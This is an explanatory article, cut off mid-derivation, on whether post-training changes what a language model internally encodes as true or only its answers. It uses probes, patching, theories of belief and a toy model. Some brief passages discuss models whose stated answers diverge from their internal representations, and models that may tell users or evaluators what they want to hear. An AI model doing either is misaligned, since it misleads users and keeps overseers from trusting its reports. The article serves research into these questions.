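# Does post-training change what a language model believes, or only what it says? The cases in between

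## Post-training and the two accounts of what it changes

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. Post-training also changes the model's answers to factual questions, and researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when an answer changes.

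Cracking your knuckles a lot does nothing in particular, but many people believe it causes arthritis. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, what happens to people who do it, and it answered that the habit may lead to arthritis. Base models usually endorse popular falsehoods like this one, but usually reject them after post-training. Does post-training change what the network represents about knuckles and joints, or only the answer it gives?

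The base model's training text can explain its error. If people on the web often follow a mention of knuckle-cracking with a warning about arthritis, a network that predicts web text well will produce the warning too. Lin and colleagues call false answers that the training text makes likely "imitative falsehoods", and they wrote the 817 questions of TruthfulQA to provoke them. Better prediction can even make these errors more common. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, and the best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, likewise describes base models as reproducing the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation.

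Base models tend to endorse misconceptions and their assistants tend to reject them, but there are exceptions in both groups. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) tested four small open base models and their released assistants on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in Llama 3.1, from 39% to 54% in Mistral, from 38% to 45% in OLMo 2 and from 62% to 68% in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 picked the right answer more often than not before any post-training, and OLMo 2 still missed more than half of the questions afterwards.

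Even these gains need careful interpretation. Yao and colleagues gave the base models plain text and the assistants their own chat format, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the prompt. The benchmark's true and false answers also differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on six surface features of the answers in a later, two-option version of the benchmark told true answers from false ones 69% of the time without seeing the question. Most of its success came from counting negations. A model that only learned to prefer answers such as "nothing happens" would therefore gain some points, though Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the right reply to a misconception.

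### How post-training works

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, each made up of an instruction and a good response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says this stage turns a model that continues a question into one that answers it.

The next stage is preference optimization. The model produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns to predict people's choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Many developers add another round of reinforcement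 learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or coding.

Yao and colleagues could follow two sets of models from stage to stage, and in both, most of the improvement on TruthfulQA came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 2, accuracy rose from 38% to 45% with supervised fine-tuning, reached 47% after DPO and ended at 45%. In Tülu 3, which is built on the Llama 3.1 base model, it rose from 41% to 50% with supervised fine-tuning and then fell to 48% by the final version.

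All these stages score only the model's output. Training nudges the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, in whatever direction makes the wanted answer more likely. Any internal change that makes the model answer "nothing in particular happens" will score well, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which change took place. Lin and colleagues noted in 2021 that, given the state of research, it would be hard to determine systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it fails to give. Researchers have since developed better ways to examine a model's internal workings.

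### Looking inside a model

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. In every layer, it computes an internal state for each token position, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. A state can depend on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes its answer from the final layer's state at the last position.

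Suppose a prompt presents the statement "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", asks whether it is true, and ends with "Answer:". Whatever the network computes about the statement has to pass from the statement's positions, through the question's, to the last position. This lets us separate two things that the answer combines. The *encoding* is how the internal states represent the statement and its truth. The *readout* is how the model turns that encoding into an answer.

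Because an internal state is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many properties of a text correspond to directions in this space, and researchers call such properties features. Truth seems to be one of them. To find its direction, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, collected a model's states for statements with known answers and subtracted one average from the other:

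v = (mean state for true statements) − (mean state for false statements)

The vector v is the truth direction. For a new statement with internal state h, the dot product v · h measures how far the state lies toward the "true" side. A simple truth probe classifies the statement as true if this number is above a cut-off. Other probes find their direction by logistic regression but use it in the same way.

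A probe shows that truth can be decoded from the model's internal states, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction v to the state h, replacing h with h + αv, and check whether the answer changes.

*Activation patching* replaces one of a model's internal states with a state stored from another run. Du and colleagues ran a model on the true statement that Paris is in France and stored its internal states. They then ran it on the false statement that Seattle is in France, swapping in one stored state at a time. If a swap moved the answer from "false" toward "true", the state at that layer and position carried information that the answer depended on. The same method works between two versions of a model. For example, one can insert the base model's states at the words about knuckles into the assistant and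 see whether it answers "arthritis" again.

### The output-wrapper account

On the output-wrapper account, post-training leaves the encoding alone and adds a small transformation that changes what the model says. The best argument for this account is that the pretraining text contains both the knuckle myth and articles that debunk it. To predict both, a network needs to have learned both claims and something about where each belongs. An assistant can then give the articles' answer without learning anything new about joints. It only has to answer as the articles do instead of repeating the rumour, so training that takes the easiest route to a better answer need not change anything deeper.

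The word "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They proposed that further training could transform an unwanted capability minimally (for instance, by negating its output), delete it, or amplify a different capability in its place. From experiments on small models with artificial tasks, they concluded that minimal transformation was typical when the old capability was somewhat useful for the new task but didn't truly fit it. In their notation, the pretrained model computes a function f that a simple linear readout can recover at some layer. Training adds a wrapper g on top of f, which remains intact, so the output becomes g(f(x)).

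*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader claim about full-sized language models. According to this hypothesis, "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and post-training teaches the model which format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so the study used 1,000.

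Both proposals date from 2023, and the second has attracted steady criticism. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reported that a model's style and formatting improved with just 100 examples while its answers stayed wrong, and that its reasoning kept improving as the examples increased. These results came from tests of mathematics and multi-step questions, so they are stronger evidence against the claim about capabilities than against the claim about facts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute to loosely defined terms and offers a formal definition. Supporters had called post-training superficial for three different reasons: it needs little data, it changes few parameters, and a good prompt can replace it.

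In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) built the most literal kind of output wrapper, one that changes only the model's last step. They froze all the layers of a Llama 2 base model and trained only the final matrix, which converts the last internal state into a score for every possible next token. The training target was the output of the official chat model. In the smaller version of Llama 2, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 66%, against 68% for the chat model. In the larger version, it rose from 23% to 55%, against 71%. Across the two model sizes, the adjusted matrix recovered 78% of the chat models' gain over the base models.

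The result strongly supports the account, with two reservations. The score depends on whether answers are informative as well as true, so part of the gain may come from answering the question at all. And Chen and colleagues showed what a wrapper could do, but the developers' own training may have worked differently. In the larger model, a third of the gain required more than a change to the final matrix.

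### The rewiring account

On the rewiring account, post-training changes what the model internally represents as true. The network builds its encoding of the knuckle statement over many layers, and training would have to alter the weights that produce this encoding, so that the states at the statement itself shift from the "true" side of the truth direction to the "false" side. The shift would also have to affect the answer, so inserting the new states into the base model should make it start to reject the myth. Other answers that depend on the fact, such as advice to a pianist who cracks their knuckles, should change too.

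Nothing in the method of post-training prevents it from changing what a model believes. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization normally update weights throughout the network, including the early layers, by the same procedure that stored facts during pretraining. They can therefore overwrite a myth that pretraining stored in the weights.

Few example dialogues, if any, will mention knuckles. If post-training still changes how the network encodes this claim, it must alter something more general, perhaps how the network weighs folk belief against medical writing whenever it encodes a health claim. That is possible, but it assumes more than a change in answer style does, and it needs evidence from inside the model. Du and colleagues provide some. They found that a base model's states for factual statements almost always still worked when patched into the post-trained model, while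 patches in the opposite direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones beside them.

### Why the difference matters

If a model represents one thing and outputs another, its answers are a poor guide to what it has learned, and it is difficult to call the model honest. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) names this as a central concern for assessing the honesty of language models. The mismatch could be in the base model or in the assistant, and the assistant would look the same to a user in both cases. Perhaps the base model already encoded the knuckle claim as false but repeated the myth because it was the likelier text, in which case post-training brought the answer into line with the encoding. Or the encoding may still match the myth, and the assistant gives a correction that nothing else in the network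 supports.

The other concern is reliability, because a thin change can fail outside the situations used in training. Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that can count the letter *a* and is then trained to count the letter *b*, on strings where *b* always appears one more time than *a*. The model can succeed by counting *a* and adding one, but it will then miscount any string that doesn't fit the pattern.

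Laubrock found something similar in a full-sized model. He trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a news text came from a human or an AI. The model's answers improved greatly on other newspaper texts, but its preferences fell below chance on chat messages, even though a probe of its internal states could still separate human messages from AI ones. By the same logic, an assistant might reject the knuckle myth in a quiz but accept it in a story or a long conversation about joint pain.

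### Four claims in one word

Calling a change a "wrapper" implies that it is small, that it sits late in the network, that further training easily undoes it, and that it leaves the encoding intact. Only the last claim answers the question about the knuckles. The other three are weak evidence for it, though they are often taken as signs of it. A small edit in an early layer can alter the states in every later layer. A few steps of retraining might restore the old answer because the old encoding was still there, or because the new one differed only slightly from it.

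A change late in the model is not necessarily small. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only the last matrix changed, but in the smaller model that matrix holds more than a hundred million numbers. Post-training may also leave an encoding largely intact even when the change is not late. Laubrock compared base and post-trained models on the same question of human or AI authorship. Probes transferred between the two versions with little loss at the positions of the text, which suggests that post-training largely preserved the encoding there. But when he joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, he found that the weights responsible for the change were mainly in the early layers.

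Post-training does not always preserve the encoding, either. Several base models misjudged negated statements, such as that a certain city is not in China, and supervised fine-tuning corrected these errors. In OLMo 2, Laubrock took the fine-tuned model's states at the words of the statement, from a layer a little over a third of the way up, and inserted them into the base model. This transferred 82% of the correction, even though all the layers above were still the base model's.

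## What would count as a change of belief

Laubrock's experiment shows that post-training can change how a model encodes a statement. Whether this is also a change of belief depends on what a belief is. Three philosophical theories of belief are common in the debate about language models. Representationalists think a belief is an internal state with a certain role. Dispositionalists think it is a pattern of behaviour and inference. Interpretationists think a system has whatever beliefs best explain and predict what it does.

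### Three theories of belief

Jerry Fodor's 1987 version of representationalism, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), sets three conditions for beliefs. They must be states that can be true or false, they must have causal powers, and our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want healthy joints and think that cracking their knuckles damages their joints will try to stop. On this view, a model's belief about knuckles would be an internal state that can be right or wrong about knuckles, affects what the model writes, and combines with its other states in roughly the way these generalisations describe.

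Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theory to language agents, which are programs built around a language model. Their main examples are agents in a simulated town. Each agent has a memory file of English sentences about what it has observed, and the program gives important sentences back to the model to plan the agent's next day. A sentence in the file can be true or false and affects what the agent does, so it easily meets Fodor's conditions. A plain language model has no memory file, so any beliefs it has would have to be in the network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests that the weights would store a model's standing representations, while the activations for a given prompt would be the representations in use at that moment. Post-training changes the weights but probes read activations, so a probe can detect a stored belief only when a prompt activates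 it.

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is nothing more than a pattern of tendencies. In Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 version, someone believes a claim if, given their needs and desires, they are disposed to act as though it were true. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for wearing a pair. On this view, the believer's brain processes matter only because they support this pattern.

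Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings among the tendencies that make up belief, so on his view a system without consciousness is at most a borderline believer. For language models he suggests a substitute, "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A model believes* that knuckle-cracking is harmless if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing, and rarely says the opposite or claims not to know. It should also draw conclusions from the claim where they matter, and keep doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

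The best-known interpretationists are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds that any system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. To exclude thermometers, he adds that treating the system as an agent has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that language models pass this kind of test when they coin names. If a model introduces "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre, we can explain the text more easily by an intention to use the name that way than by the details of the network.

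An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, because a change in either can explain a change in behaviour. A model that starts to call knuckle-cracking harmless may have changed its belief, or it may have kept the belief and gained a desire to sound like a doctor. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's approach and explain why it is harder to apply to models than to animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in an ordinary chat its only actions are further statements.

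According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman suggest that assistants want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. If an assistant does want to be honest, its statement that knuckle-cracking is harmless is good evidence that it believes this.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the representationalist idea testable. It proposes four criteria that an internal representation of truth, such as a truth direction, should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

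Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. An inaccurate representation could hardly help explain why the model performs well. The model can still have false beliefs, as long as it gets enough of the plain cases right. Coherence means that the representation is consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of each as false. It should also cover compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

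Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities should also do so for statements about the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this criterion partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers. They also cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

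Use means that the model relies on the representation when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some shelter, the model was probably using the representation.

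Post-training could change any one of these properties without changing the others much. It could raise accuracy by moving the knuckle claim and other myths from the true side to the false side, which is the change the rewiring account describes. The corrections to negated statements that Laubrock traced are mainly a gain in coherence. Training on questions from many fields could align several separate truth directions, so that a probe fitted to geography would begin to work on medicine even though no claim had changed sides.

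Post-training could also leave the representation unchanged but make the model's answer depend on it more. If the base model already encoded the knuckle claim as false, this would be enough to correct the answer. The encoding would be the same as before, as the output-wrapper account says, but the belief could still have changed, because a representation becomes more belief-like by these criteria when it starts to guide the model's answers. One could fairly say that the base model only stored the fact, while the assistant believes it.

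All four criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss change over time, but they hesitate to require any stability while training changes the weights. They therefore offer no rule for deciding whether a state in the assistant is the same belief as a state in the base model, and anyone comparing the two has to supply one.

### A test case

Suppose that a base model endorses the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and that a well-made truth probe classifies the myth as true. After post-training, the probe gives the same reading, but the assistant now says that knuckle-cracking is harmless. It tells a worried pianist that she can carry on, infers that her grandfather's arthritis must have had another cause, and maintains its answer when she says that everyone in her family disagrees. Researchers who implant new claims in models measure this kind of behaviour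 as part of belief depth. Has the model changed its belief?

For a dispositionalist, the assistant's belief has changed. The assistant meets Schwitzgebel's behavioural conditions, and the probe measures internal states, which on this view are not part of the belief. The probe's reading might still give researchers a useful reason to look for lapses. If the myth returns when the assistant writes a story, or late in a long conversation, then its behaviour is patchier than it seemed, and so is its belief. But the lapses would be the evidence for that, and the reading would only have prompted the search.

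An interpretationist will probably agree, after considering the rival explanation that the model still believes the myth but says what people want to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain a model's shifting answers. In the test case, a model that wanted only to please the pianist would have given way to her, so the model's firmness counts against this explanation. A subtler rival, such as a desire to please the developers, might predict exactly the same behaviour as a change of belief in every situation. Smith and colleagues accept that in such cases there may be no fact about which description is correct.

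For a representationalist, the answer depends on what else is in the network. The state that the probe reads has not changed, but it is no longer a belief in Fodor's sense, because such a belief has to guide what the model infers and says. The model's advice to the pianist, its inference about her grandfather and its reply to her objection all contradict that state. A representationalist should therefore look for another state that represents the new claim and causes all three responses. If there is one, the belief has changed, and the probe was reading something else, perhaps what people commonly say about knuckles. If there is none, and a separate habit produces each response, the model has no belief on the matter, even if it argues well.

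The network might also keep the old state and negate it at a later step, as with the wrapper Jain and colleagues describe. It would then treat the myth as false in every computation after that step. Philosophers who think a state gets its meaning from its effects will say the old state now means something different, while those who think it gets its meaning from the information it carries may say its meaning hasn't changed.

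Patching and steering experiments can settle part of this disagreement by showing whether one state drives all the responses or the network produces them separately. If it produces them separately, the dispositionalist will still say that the belief has changed, and the representationalist will say that there is no belief, even though they agree about every activation and every answer. Their remaining dispute is about which theory of belief is right, and no further measurement of the model will settle it.

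The three theories differ less on the opposite case, in which the probe's reading changes but the model's behaviour does not. Under all three, a state that affects nothing the model does is not a belief.

### Whose belief it is

The test case also leaves open who or what has the belief. A language model can write as a physician, a conspiracy theorist or a Shakespearean villain, and these characters disagree about much. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed understanding language models' behaviour as role play. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, the network is a simulator that can generate a vast range of characters to suit the context. Keeling and Street (2026) add in *What’s it like to be a chat?* that, under this proposal, many characters are possible at the start of a conversation and the range narrows as it goes on.

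If this is right, the assistant character can change its mind while the network's representations stay the same. Suppose, as in the output-wrapper account, that the base model has already learned both the myth and the medical articles' correction of it. When a prompt calls for a dialogue with an AI assistant, the base model writes one in which the assistant repeats the myth. Post-training then strengthens only the link between the assistant and the medical articles. The assistant now rejects the myth, argues against it and gives sound advice to pianists, because a character who believed the articles would do so. The network still encodes both claims as before. Similarly, a novelist can revise a draft to make a gullible character sceptical without changing her own opinions.

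This would explain the test case if the probe detects what the network encodes about knuckles regardless of which character is speaking. It is uncertain whether probes work this way, because Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which the truth direction depended on the character.

It may also be wrong to say that the assistant changed its mind. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer proposal, the persona selection model, in which post-training makes the network favour the helpful assistant over the many other characters it learned in pretraining. If the base model usually answered as an anonymous web user and the post-trained model answers as the assistant, then the answers come from two characters with different beliefs, and neither character has changed its mind.

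In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the things we talk to are virtual entities, each bound to the memory thread of one conversation. He ascribes quasi-beliefs to them, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not they really are believers. Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons for not identifying these entities with the abstract model or the hardware. The model does not change as a conversation proceeds, and its behaviour varies too much across conversations for one set of beliefs to fit it. The hardware can change during a conversation, for example from a server in New York to one in Texas. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea, on which a session about poetry and a session of chess involve two agents with different beliefs and desires.

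The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only a transcript connects the steps of such a conversation. A patient who sees a new doctor at every visit does not have the same doctor throughout just because each one reads the last one's notes. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model, unlike two doctors, have the same dispositions when given the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin add that the network uses both the earlier words and the internal states it computed for them. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they count 64,000 connections to these earlier states behind a single prediction once the text is a hundred tokens long.

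If beliefs belong to conversations, post-training cannot, strictly speaking, change anyone's belief, because no conversation lasts through it. It changes which beliefs a new conversation starts with, and those beliefs can then shift during the conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) let models reason for a while, split the run into branches, and elicited each branch's beliefs independently. It found that the beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so what a model believes in one conversation can differ from what it believes at the start of the next.

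### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some sceptics think these questions start from a mistake. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make it easy to see these systems as more human than they are. In his view, a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and as a by-product we track the truth about many things. Similarly, a network that has to predict text may track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

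*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) raises a different doubt, specifically about base models. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. A base model's states do their job if they help it predict text, and a false picture of the world could sometimes do that better than a true one. So these states may represent the world without being beliefs. If raters reward truthful answers during post-training, truth can become part of what the states are for. On this view, the base model never believed the knuckle myth, and the model got its first belief on the subject from post-training.

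This argument depends on what post-training rewards, and raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on an agent's behaviour cannot by itself guarantee that the agent will report its beliefs, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept. If training selects an internal state because it predicts approval, then approval is the state's standard of correctness, and by Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning the state is not a belief.

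A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then worked its way to the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply.

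Prompts can seem to change what a model believes about itself. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. When they instead gave it an obviously fictional role, it almost always dropped the role once they said it could stop role-playing. They concluded that some prompts only get the model to play a role while others may change its beliefs, and that it can be hard to tell which has happened.

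*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that the way a question is framed has substantially less effect on the most capable models than on less capable ones. Schwitzgebel had also found excellent stability on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Base models are harder to assess, because one may repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis after a page of folk remedies and reject it after a page from a medical journal. A fair comparison between a base model and the assistant therefore needs many contexts, and its result will be a matter of degree.

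Researchers need only a functional notion of belief to study what post-training changes. They can define a belief by its function, check whether anything in the base model and in the assistant serves that function for the knuckle claim, and compare the two without deciding whether either has a mind. Friedl and colleagues take this approach. They note that there is no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world.

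Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that notions like quasi-belief apply too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, would count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not seem to be one of degree. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That may be true for deciding what we owe these systems. To compare two versions of a network, however, researchers can simply set a standard that ELIZA would fail, such as drawing new conclusions from a claim and defending it against objections.

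A functional definition of belief still has to specify which functions count and whose belief is at issue. In the test case, the assistant now reasons from the new claim, but the encoding that the probe measures has not changed. Both are facts about how the system functions, so a researcher who calls either one "the model's belief" should say which they mean.

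## Five internal changes that give the same new answer

Suppose a base model endorses the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the assistant trained from it rejects the myth. In a toy model with invented numbers, at least five different internal changes can produce the same new answer. Only two of them match the two accounts, in which post-training either changes how the network encodes the claim or adds a wrapper to the output.

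### A toy model of one answer

Let a model's answer depend on two quantities. The first, t, is the model's internal evidence that a claim is true, and it is negative when the evidence points the other way. The other, c, measures how common the claim is in text: +1 if it is more common than its denial and −1 if it is rarer. The model multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results:

L = a·t + b·c

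L is the log-odds of endorsing the claim, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of endorsing it and 1 − p is the probability of rejecting it. Therefore p = 1/(1 + e^−L), and endorsing and rejecting are equally likely when L is 0.

For the knuckle myth, let t = −1 and c = +1, with weights a = 1 and b = 2. Then L = −1 + 2 = 1, and the base model endorses the myth 73% of the time. It already has some evidence against the myth, but gives popularity twice as much weight. After post-training, the model endorses the myth only 12% of the time, which corresponds to L = −2, a drop of 3.

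A real network has no single number for t or c, but there is some empirical support for adding up influences on the log-odds scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Llama 3.1 whether it would say things that a narcissist or a psychopath might say. They varied how many sample answers from such a character came before the question, and how strongly they steered the model's internal states towards the character. Their formula for the log-odds adds a fixed starting value, a term that grows with the number of samples and a term proportional to the steering. At steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answer rates. They fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and it breaks down when the steering is very strong.

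Two further tests help to separate the five changes. We can ask the question in plain text, without the chat format that post-training uses, and see whether the old answer returns. We can also have the model play "the neighbour", a character who trusts folk wisdom. Suppose that playing the neighbour adds 1.2 to the weight on popularity. The base model then has L = −1 + 3.2 = 2.2 when it writes as the neighbour, and it endorses the myth 90% of the time.

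### Encoding change and reweighting

In an *encoding change*, t falls from −1 to −4 and the weights stay the same, so L = −4 + 2 = −2. This is the change the rewiring account describes. It doesn't depend on the chat format, so the model still endorses the myth only 12% of the time in plain text. The neighbour also endorses it less often than before, 31% of the time (L = −4 + 3.2 = −0.8), because the neighbour's lines draw on t. If they drew on popularity alone, the neighbour would repeat the myth as often as before, just as someone who knows the earth is round can write a convincing flat-earther.

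In a *reweighting*, t stays at −1 but the model uses it differently. Suppose a rises to 2.5 and b falls to 0.5. Then L = −2.5 + 0.5 = −2. No new feature is needed, and a probe that measured t would give the same reading before and after. If the new weights apply everywhere, plain text does not bring back the old answer. The neighbour endorses the myth 31% of the time, the same as after the encoding change, so the neighbour's answers cannot distinguish the two changes.

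Testing other claims can distinguish an encoding change from a reweighting, because an encoding change might affect only the claim about knuckles, whereas a reweighting affects every claim on which truth and popularity disagree. Take a true claim that is rarer than its denial, with t = +1 and c = −1. The base model endorses it 27% of the time (L = 1 − 2 = −1), and the reweighted model 88% of the time (L = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2). A single adjustment could correct hundreds of misconceptions, which would explain how dialogues about other subjects can change the answer about knuckles.

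The new weights might also take effect only in chat format, in which case the 73% would return in plain text. This is a realistic possibility, given what is known about attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions to later ones. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that base models already contain the heads that make a model follow a user's wrong hint. About 200 ordinary assistant dialogues, none containing such a hint, were enough to make these heads active in chat format.

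### Persona shift

In a *persona shift*, the model changes which character it writes as. Suppose that the base model answers sometimes as the neighbour, who endorses the myth 90% of the time, and sometimes as a doctor, who endorses it 10% of the time. If the neighbour's share is 79%, the mixture endorses the myth at the familiar rate:

0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 0.73

Post-training then cuts the neighbour's share to 2.4%, and the model's rate of endorsing the myth falls to 12%. The evidence t and both characters' own rates stay the same. If the new shares apply only to the assistant's side of a chat, the model still endorses the myth 73% of the time in plain text. When asked to answer as the neighbour, it endorses the myth 90% of the time in either format, as it did before post-training.

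Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think much of post-training works roughly like this, though they expect it to refine the assistant character as well as select it. They discuss a stricter view in which training resembles updating on evidence, so each training answer makes the characters who would have given it more probable and the others less probable.

In the toy model, this could happen quickly. The doctor rejects a myth of this kind 90% of the time and the neighbour 10%, so each rejection in the training data divides the odds of the neighbour by nine. By Bayes' rule, two rejections would reduce the neighbour's share from 79% to 4.4%, and three would reduce it to 0.5%. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule so neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict view somewhat too strong for the evidence. They report that post-trained models usually continue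 plain text much as base models do, but that the assistant's traits sometimes leak into it. If they do, the neighbour's share would fall in plain text too, and only part of the old answer would come back.

### Readout switch and wrapper

A network can represent the same claim in more than one place. Suppose another representation, s, has the value −2 and is located at token positions other than the statement's own. In a *readout switch*, the answer comes to depend on s instead of t and c, so L = s = −2. The old evidence at the statement is still −1, but it no longer affects the answer.

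The effect of plain text on the answer depends on where s is. If s is at the words of the question, it is present in every format and the rate stays at 12%. If s is at the markers that the chat format puts around a message, removing the markers also removes s, and a model that goes back to using t and c will again endorse the myth 73% of the time. The neighbour endorses it 12% of the time, because popularity no longer enters the calculation, unless s itself varies with the character. A change at positions other than the words of the question is plausible, because in Laubrock's experiments the effect of post-training on two kinds of judgment was at the positions after the text, from about the middle of the network upwards.

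A *wrapper*, in the toy model, subtracts 3 from the finished sum, and only in chat format:

L = a·t + b·c − 3 = −2

The evidence and both weights are unchanged. In plain text the subtraction disappears and the figure returns to 73%. The neighbour endorses the myth 31% of the time in chat format (L = 2.2 − 3 = −0.8) and 90% of the time in plain text. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which the network simulates characters as before but its output passes through a content filter.

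Because the wrapper subtracts the same constant from L for every claim, it would also make some other answers worse. Take a true claim that is also popular, with t = +1 and c = +1. The base model and the reweighted model both endorse it 95% of the time (L = 3). The wrapper lowers L to 0 and the rate to 50%, because subtracting a constant makes the model less likely to endorse any claim. Laubrock separates these two kinds of change using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that distinguishes how well a judge can tell two classes apart from how far the judge leans towards one answer. Subtracting a constant changes only the leaning. When post-training corrected the models' answers about negated statements, the models became better at telling true statements from false ones, so a constant cannot explain that correction.

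A better wrapper would subtract 3 only from popular falsehoods. But it would have to use both t and c to find them, which would make it hard to distinguish from a new way of weighing t and c.

### What the training objective determines

Reinforcement learning for language models typically combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that best satisfies this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With only two possible answers, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

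new L = old L + (reward for endorsing − reward for rejecting) / β

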